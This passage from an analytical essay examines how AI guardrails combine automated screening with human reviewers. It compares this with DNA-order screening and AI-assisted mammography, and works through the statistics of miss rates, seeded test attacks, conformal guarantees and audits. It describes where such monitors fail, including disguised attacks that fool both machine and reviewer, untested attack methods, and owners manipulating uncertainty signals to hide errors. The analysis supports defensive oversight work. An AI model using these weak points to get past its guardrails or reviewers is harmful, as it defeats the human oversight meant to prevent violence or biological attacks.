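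$$p\,s\,L > (1-p)\,d.$$

Suppose police prevent one in four of the attacks that reported users would otherwise carry out, and an unnecessary report does a ten-thousandth as much harm as an attack (both numbers are invented). OpenAI should then report anyone with more than about a 1-in-2,500 chance of attacking. Among users near that cutoff, it would report about 2,500 people for each attacker and 10,000 for each attack prevented.

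A cutoff of 10% would spare nearly all of those people, but on the same assumptions it would be right only if an unnecessary referral did 1/36 as much harm as an attack. That ratio seems far too high for an awkward conversation with a police officer, but it is less unreasonable for 54 days in custody or an armed police visit that goes wrong.

The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause them and their families. Referring users to the police also affects people whom OpenAI never reports. Someone with violent thoughts may confide in a chatbot because nobody else is listening, and may stop if the police could find out. OpenAI would then miss the warning, and that person would lose a chance to be talked out of violence.

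Techdirt had made a broader objection before the shooting, after the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family sued OpenAI. It argued that understandable demands for accountability had led the company to announce that it would spy on conversations and report users to the police. On this view, lawsuits push a company towards more surveillance. A company can face 37 lawsuits over one missed attacker, while most people it wrongly reports will never sue.

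Greater privacy would make human review harder. OpenAI plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that not even the company can read them. Automated systems would look for danger, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small, carefully vetted team. This would keep curious employees from reading harmless users' messages. But staff could no longer look through other conversations for dangers the software had missed, so the process would depend more on what the software flagged first.

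Some of OpenAI's newer measures need no reviewer. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and be able to end conversations with users who remain fixated on hurting someone. These restrictions will frustrate some historians and novelists, but a refused answer is much less intrusive than a police visit. The restrictions also take effect before the user has the information, whereas a ban or referral comes afterwards.

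### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA can review an order before the customer has anything dangerous. A laboratory submits a genetic sequence, and the manufacturer builds and ships it, often days or weeks later. Many large manufacturers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009 whose members agree to screen orders and customers.

Software compares the order with known sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins, and a match triggers the review. Matching orders are often legitimate, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives and researchers need genes from dangerous ones to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests. Staff trained in biology therefore check what the sequence does and who ordered it.

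The US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) advises manufacturers to assess both the sequence and the customer. If a sequence is worrying, they are advised to check that the customer has a legitimate use for it before filling the order, and to contact the FBI if they can't resolve their concerns.

These reviewers have advantages that a virologist judging the virology question lacks. The manufacturer knows the customer's name and delivery address. A reviewer can ask about the project, check that the laboratory exists, and call its safety officer. The customer already expects to wait, so one more day may not matter much. A chatbot user who expects an answer within seconds may leave long before a reviewer can call anyone.

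Some AI services could copy this arrangement for their riskiest features. A company could verify laboratories in advance and offer detailed virology help only to them, settling many questions about identity before requests reached the queue. Some questions about intent would remain, because an attacker can work at a real laboratory.

Price competition can also discourage careful review. Suppose a manufacturer earns $20 per order, and each flagged order takes an hour of expert review at $60. If the software flags one order in 50, review costs an average of $1.20 per order. If it flags one in five, the average is $12, more than half the profit. A competitor that skips the review can charge less, so careful companies have a reason to want rules that apply to everyone.

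Governments have only partly provided rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. In 2024, the White House science office issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from manufacturers that screen their orders. An executive order in May 2025 directed the office to revise or replace the framework. The British government's 2024 guidance is voluntary.

DNA manufacturers learn much more about their false alarms than about their misses, because a vaccine researcher will complain about a late order, but a customer who wrongly receives a dangerous gene won't report it. Nobody is publicly known to have carried out an attack with DNA ordered this way. This is weak evidence that the reviewers are skilled, because it would also be true if nobody had ever tried.

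### Mammograms with one reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

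Radiologists called a woman back for further tests if they judged that the image justified it. Those tests showed which of the recalled women had cancer. Researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Radiologists had missed some of these at the screening, while others grew quickly afterwards.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The workload figures come from an earlier report by Hernström and colleagues (2025). Each group had about 53,000 women.

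| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | about 61,000 | about 110,000 |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers than those without it, with 44% fewer readings and no increase in false alarms. This is some of the best evidence that software can direct human attention without making screening less safe. The result is also reassuring about automation bias, since the radiologists saw the machine's scores and still did well overall.

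However, the higher detection rate may overstate the benefit. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Finding such cancers raises the share found at screening, even if it prevents no interval cancers.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

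The trial also did not test the riskiest step in a guardrail, letting the machine approve cases alone. A radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest score, and the software determined only which ones got a second reading. An AI service could not have a person check every request.

CoDoC, an earlier system that Google researchers published in 2023, did let a diagnostic AI decide some cases. CoDoC learned from past cases when to trust the AI's score and when to defer to a clinician. On old British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers and missed no more cancers. It would also have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. But these results came from a simulation on stored records, whereas the Swedish trial tested a working service. Training CoDoC also required records of which past patients had cancer, and a guardrail against outbreaks has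 no comparable records.

### Who finds out about the misses?

The three systems share a basic design, but their reviewers work with very different information and feedback.

| | OpenAI | DNA manufacturers | Swedish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Signs of violence in a conversation | A match with a dangerous sequence | Every mammogram gets one reader, and the highest scores get two |
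| Who reviews | Trained staff, with experts for difficult cases | Staff with training in biology | Radiologists |
| Standard for action | Policy violation for a ban, credible and imminent risk for a referral | Doubt about whether the use is legitimate | Suspected cancer |
| How a miss comes to light | A crime, if someone links it to an account | An attack, if investigators trace the DNA | A later cancer diagnosis |

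A hospital can connect a later diagnosis with the earlier mammogram, and a radiologist can check whether the cancer was visible. The patient has no reason to hide the cancer, and doctors will probably find it whatever the first radiologist decided. This feedback doesn't depend on the first radiologist admitting or even noticing a mistake.

Even so, finding 175 interval cancers took about 106,000 women and roughly two years of follow-up, and the comparison between the groups was still uncertain. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million requests a day, the guardrail allowed one dangerous request a day. It would miss 175 in less than six months, but nobody would have a list of them.

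For violence, OpenAI could get closer to the hospitals' position by checking after every serious attack whether the attacker had an account, whether the software had flagged it, and what the reviewers decided. It did part of this after Tumbler Ridge, when the attacker's name led it to the second account. Doing this routinely would give it a count of known misses, though the count would leave out attackers whose accounts it could not identify. For engineered outbreaks, the first known miss could be the catastrophe the reviewers were meant to prevent.

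## How could anyone show that the combined system is safe?

A company guarding against outbreaks has to estimate the combined miss rate of its guardrail and reviewers before the first miss occurs.

### The miss rate of the whole system

A harmful request gets through if the guardrail allows it, or if the guardrail escalates it and a reviewer approves it. Let *a* be the share of harmful requests that the guardrail allows, *e* the share it escalates and *m* the reviewers' miss rate on the escalated ones. The system's miss rate is

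$$M = a + e\,m.$$

Suppose the guardrail flags 90% of harmful requests for review, and reviewers catch 90% of those. Then *M* = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, so 19% get through. Perfect reviewers would only lower this to 10%. If the guardrail and the reviewers were equally good, each would have to catch about 99.5% for the system to miss 1%.

Two checks with unrelated errors would let only 1% through if both covered every request, but in deferral nobody rechecks what the guardrail allows.

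The guardrail's errors and the reviewers' errors are rarely independent. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002) treated a person reading X-rays with a computer's help as one system, and focused on how often the two fail together. In deferral, shared errors do the most damage when a company tests its reviewers on cases unlike the ones the guardrail escalates. In the earlier table of 100,000 requests, the guardrail blocked 12 of the 20 harmful ones, escalated 6 and allowed 2. If reviewers miss 10% of the escalated ones, *M* is 13%. But that 10% may come from a test that included obvious attacks, which this guardrail blocks by itself. If the disguises that made the guardrail unsure also confuse reviewers, and they miss 40% of the escalated harmful requests, *M* is 22%.

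Shared errors can also lower the total slightly when every suspicious request goes to a person. Suppose half of all attacks are plain and half are disguised. The guardrail and the reviewers each catch 99% of the plain ones and 81% of the disguised ones. Both still catch 90% on average, but *M* is 18.2% instead of 19%, because the guardrail has already missed many of the attacks that reviewers would have missed.

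Sending the doubtful cases to a stronger model doesn't avoid the problem. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that cheap decision models and the language models that judge their harder cases tend to get the same items wrong.

### What seeded cases can prove

Seeded cases can measure *M* as well as keep reviewers alert, but only if the test attacks arrive the way a real user's request would. An attack placed directly in the review queue measures only *m*.

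If the system misses a share *M* of attacks, its chance of catching all of *n* independent ones is (1 − *M*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-M)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The earlier rule of thumb follows from this, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Each miss raises the bound.

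| Seeded attacks | Upper bound with no misses | With one miss | With three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

A company can't show that the system is safe by repeating a test until the system gets a perfect score. A system that misses 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 new attacks in one test, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten such tests.

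A team that reviews 5,000 cases a day could get through 3,000 seeded attacks in 60 days, at 50 a day, using at most 1% of its time. But those 50 would outnumber the seven or so real dangers in the team's daily queue, and people miss fewer dangers when dangers are more common. The measured miss rate therefore applies only while the company keeps seeding attacks at the same rate.

The attacks also have to be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of 30 ideas are not. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied AI judges that decide whether an AI agent completed its task. Attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together. If each task has *k* attempts and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then *n* attempts carry as much information as

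$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. One collection had 520 attempts at only 13 tasks, with a correlation of 0.43, and was worth about 30 independent attempts. With that many, a perfect score would support a miss rate below 10%, not the 0.6% that 3/520 suggests. On another collection, a standard method promised with 95% confidence that a judge could decide 98% of the attempts within an error limit. When Gan and colleagues redrew the set of tasks at random, the errors exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time.

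Even with independent attacks, the bound covers only dangers that resemble the seeded ones. The calculation assumes that the company drew its test cases at random from the attacks it will face, and nobody has a list of those. Suppose 5% of real attacks use a method that no tester thought of, and half of them get through. The system then misses at least 2.5% of all attacks, even if it passed all 3,000 tests. Attackers also have a reason to look for methods the testers missed.

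A low miss rate may not be enough. If ten dangerous requests arrive every day, a system that misses 0.1% of them lets one through about every 100 days.

### Guarantees for systems that abstain

Seeded attacks test a system after its designers have chosen the cutoffs. Other methods choose a cutoff that comes with a statistical guarantee. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents one for language models that judge which of two AI answers people would prefer. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human raters. Using about 500 comparisons that people have already judged, the method starts with a very strict confidence cutoff and gradually lowers it, calculating an upper bound on the disagreement rate at each step. It keeps the last cutoff for which that bound is within the limit the target allows. This cutoff has at least a 90% chance of meeting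 the target on new comparisons from the same source. Comparisons below the cutoff go to a stronger model rather than a person, and the system abstains if no model is confident enough.

In 1,000 random splits of a collection of summaries, this method met the 90% target 90.8% of the time and decided 56% of the comparisons. GPT-4 with a cutoff that reached 90% on the known cases, but had no safety margin, met the target less than half the time. In a separate test on chatbot answers, individual human raters agreed with the majority on 90% of the comparisons the system decided and 82% of those it skipped, so cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for its reviewers.

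Each guarantee limits one particular kind of error, which may not be the one that matters. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, built a guardrail for AI agents that operate phones. It executes low-risk actions and holds back the others, for example to ask the user for confirmation. To set the cutoff, the method counts how many harmful actions, *k*, the guardrail would have executed among *n* labelled ones, and picks the loosest cutoff for which

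$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \leq \alpha.$$

If new actions come from the same source as the labelled ones, then on average at most a share α of all proposed actions will be both harmful and executed. As with selective risk, a guardrail that allowed everything in the table of 100,000 requests would easily meet a limit of 1%. A limit of one in a million would require at least 999,999 labelled actions, even if none of the executed ones were harmful. On a public test of phone agents, this guardrail caught 76% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 54% of the safe ones.

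*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) limits false alarms instead. On public email datasets, its method cut Claude Sonnet 4's false alarms from 4% to 0.8% but raised the share of harmful emails the model missed from 6.2% to 12.5%. Fewer false alarms would help a company with an overloaded review queue. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) does limit missed findings, but only in the advice a machine gives to a human decision-maker, who can still ignore it.

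None of these guarantees holds when the cases change. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set cutoffs on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's overall error rate was above the target. Errors exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A monitor that was given the right answer after each decision correctly withheld certification from all 16, but a company doesn't get that feedback on the requests it allows.

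A change in the mix of familiar cases can be enough to push a system past its error limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single cutoff exceeded its limit in 15% to 47% of trials once hard questions became more common. Separate cutoffs for each level of difficulty worked better. A guardrail would similarly need separate tests for viruses, nerve agents and so on, so ten kinds of danger would require ten sets of tests, each with 3,000 seeded attacks.

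Designers can make a system more cautious when cases look unfamiliar. Saeed and colleagues combined several signs of uncertainty and tested cutoffs under changed conditions. Their best method exceeded a 10% error target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 9 to 14 for conformal prediction. They acknowledge that no guarantee is possible for kinds of change the designers haven't seen.

### Including the reviewers in the test

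The guarantees above don't cover what happens after a person takes over. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include that step. Their method, READY, comes from the AI data company Scale AI and calculates the reliability of the whole system as

$$R = c\,p_{\text{model}} + (1-c)\,p_{\text{reviewer}},$$

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review and the two *p*s are the success rates on accepted and reviewed cases.

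One study tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each system, the researchers used half of the cases to find the confidence cutoff that needed the least human review, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the 95% lower bound on the combined reliability of the AI and human reviewers was at least 76%. Fifteen qualified, one of them only by sending every case to a person.

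| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Lower bound on reliability | Reviewer success needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 72.5% | even 100% is too low |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy but failed because it sent so few cases to review that even perfect reviewers could not have made up for its errors on the rest.

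However, no reviewers took part in the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would resolve 90% of the cases they received, and they say future tests should measure the actual rate. They also repeated the analysis with other assumptions, across 31 reliability targets. When they lowered the assumed rate to 80%, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53% to 76%, and every case went to a person in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target.

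The last column of the table is the most useful idea for a guardrail, because it turns an assumption about reviewers into a requirement that a company can test. If the whole system may miss at most a share *T* of attacks, the reviewers' miss rate can be no higher than

$$m_{\max} = \frac{T-a}{e}.$$

If the system may let through at most 1% of attacks, a guardrail that allows 0.4% of them and escalates 30% needs reviewers who miss no more than 2% of the escalated attacks. The guardrail in the earlier table allows 10% of attacks without escalating them, so that system would miss the target however good its reviewers were.

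### Auditing real cases

Real traffic may contain dangers that no tester thought of, so audits should sample requests the guardrail allowed as well as those it escalated. An audit of the review queue alone can't estimate *a*.

A random sample of 100 allowed requests a day would almost never contain one of the rarest dangers, so a clean audit is weak evidence of safety. If a year of audits finds none, the 3/*n* rule shows only that fewer than about 1 in 12,000 allowed requests is dangerous. On a service with 100 million requests a day, that could mean up to about 8,000 dangerous requests daily. Only ten actually arrive each day, so a guardrail that missed all ten would almost certainly pass the audit.

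Auditors can find missed dangerous requests faster by concentrating on requests that scored just below the cutoff. Suppose this group has a million allowed requests a day and includes half of the dangerous requests that the guardrail allows, or one every two days. Checking 1,000 of the group a day would find a dangerous request about every five and a half years. Checking 1,000 a day at random from all the traffic would take about 270 years to find one. Some of the sample should still be random, because the guardrail gives some dangerous requests scores far below the cutoff. Auditors could also reread everything the guardrail allowed from users whom the company later banned.

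Someone other than the company should choose the sample. Rabanser shows that a model's owner can manipulate its uncertainty signals to hide errors while its accuracy stays high. The proposed defence combines a calibration audit with cryptographic proof about the model actually running.

For escalated cases, a company can give some of the queue to a second reviewer who sees neither the guardrail's verdict nor the first reviewer's. Besides catching mistakes, this gives an estimate of how many dangers both reviewers missed. If the first finds *n*<sub>1</sub> dangerous requests, the second finds *n*<sub>2</sub> and both find *n*<sub>12</sub> of the same ones, the estimated total is

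$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}}.$$

If two reviewers check the same requests separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many dangerous requests there are in total. Biologists count fish in a lake the same way. If the reviewers find eight and nine dangerous requests, with six in common, the estimated total is 8 × 9 / 6 = 12. Together they found 11, so they probably missed one. If the queue receives seven dangerous requests a day, having both reviewers check a tenth of it would collect a dozen in under three weeks. But the formula assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If the requests they checked also included three attacks of a kind that neither could recognise, the estimate would still be 12.

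Companies should also track disagreement between reviewers, but a simple agreement rate is misleading when nearly every case is harmless. Two reviewers who each block a random 1% of requests, without reading any, will agree on 98% of them. A more informative measure is how often the second reviewer also blocks a request that the first one blocked, which is 1% for the random pair. If reviewers disagree much more about fermentation than about viruses, the policy on fermentation may be unclear, or one of the reviewers may lack the knowledge to judge it.

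### Does deferral remove the number nobody can check?

A guardrail that decides every case alone needs a cutoff on the probability of harm, and almost no data can validate a probability of one in a million. Supporters of deferral can argue that if people judge the uncertain cases, the guardrail only has to rank requests by risk, and its probabilities don't have to be right. Chatrath and colleagues make this point about confidence scores in READY, and Feng and colleagues say their guarantee holds "regardless of the model's raw calibration quality". The remaining numbers are also easier to measure. Showing that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of a known kind of attack takes 300 seeded attacks, compared with three million harmless cases to validate a probability of one in a million.

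The opposing view is that deferral only replaces one unvalidated number with others. A cutoff still determines which requests nobody reads, and if the company sets it by the number of reviewers it can afford, nobody has shown that the requests below it are safe. The expert's error rate also needs to be validated, and in READY it was only an assumption. For the virology question, showing that review is better than blocking would take about 1,200 attacks, all of them similar to the attacks the expert will really face.

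The critics are right that testing reviewers can't show that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely, because that depends on how many people will attempt an attack and how many would succeed with the answer, and the tests measure neither. But deferral does make a narrower claim testable, because the miss rate is the share of attacks that the system fails to stop, and it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. A company could honestly say that, with 95% confidence, its current system stops 99.9% of attacks like those in its test.

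How much a company has to prove also depends on what review replaces. If the guardrail would otherwise have allowed the escalated requests, any reviewer who catches some attacks is an improvement. If it would have blocked them, review raises the miss rate from *a* to *a* + *em*, and the company needs good evidence that *m* is small. That evidence has to include attacks its own experts didn't invent, because the people who write the seeded cases may share the reviewers' blind spots.
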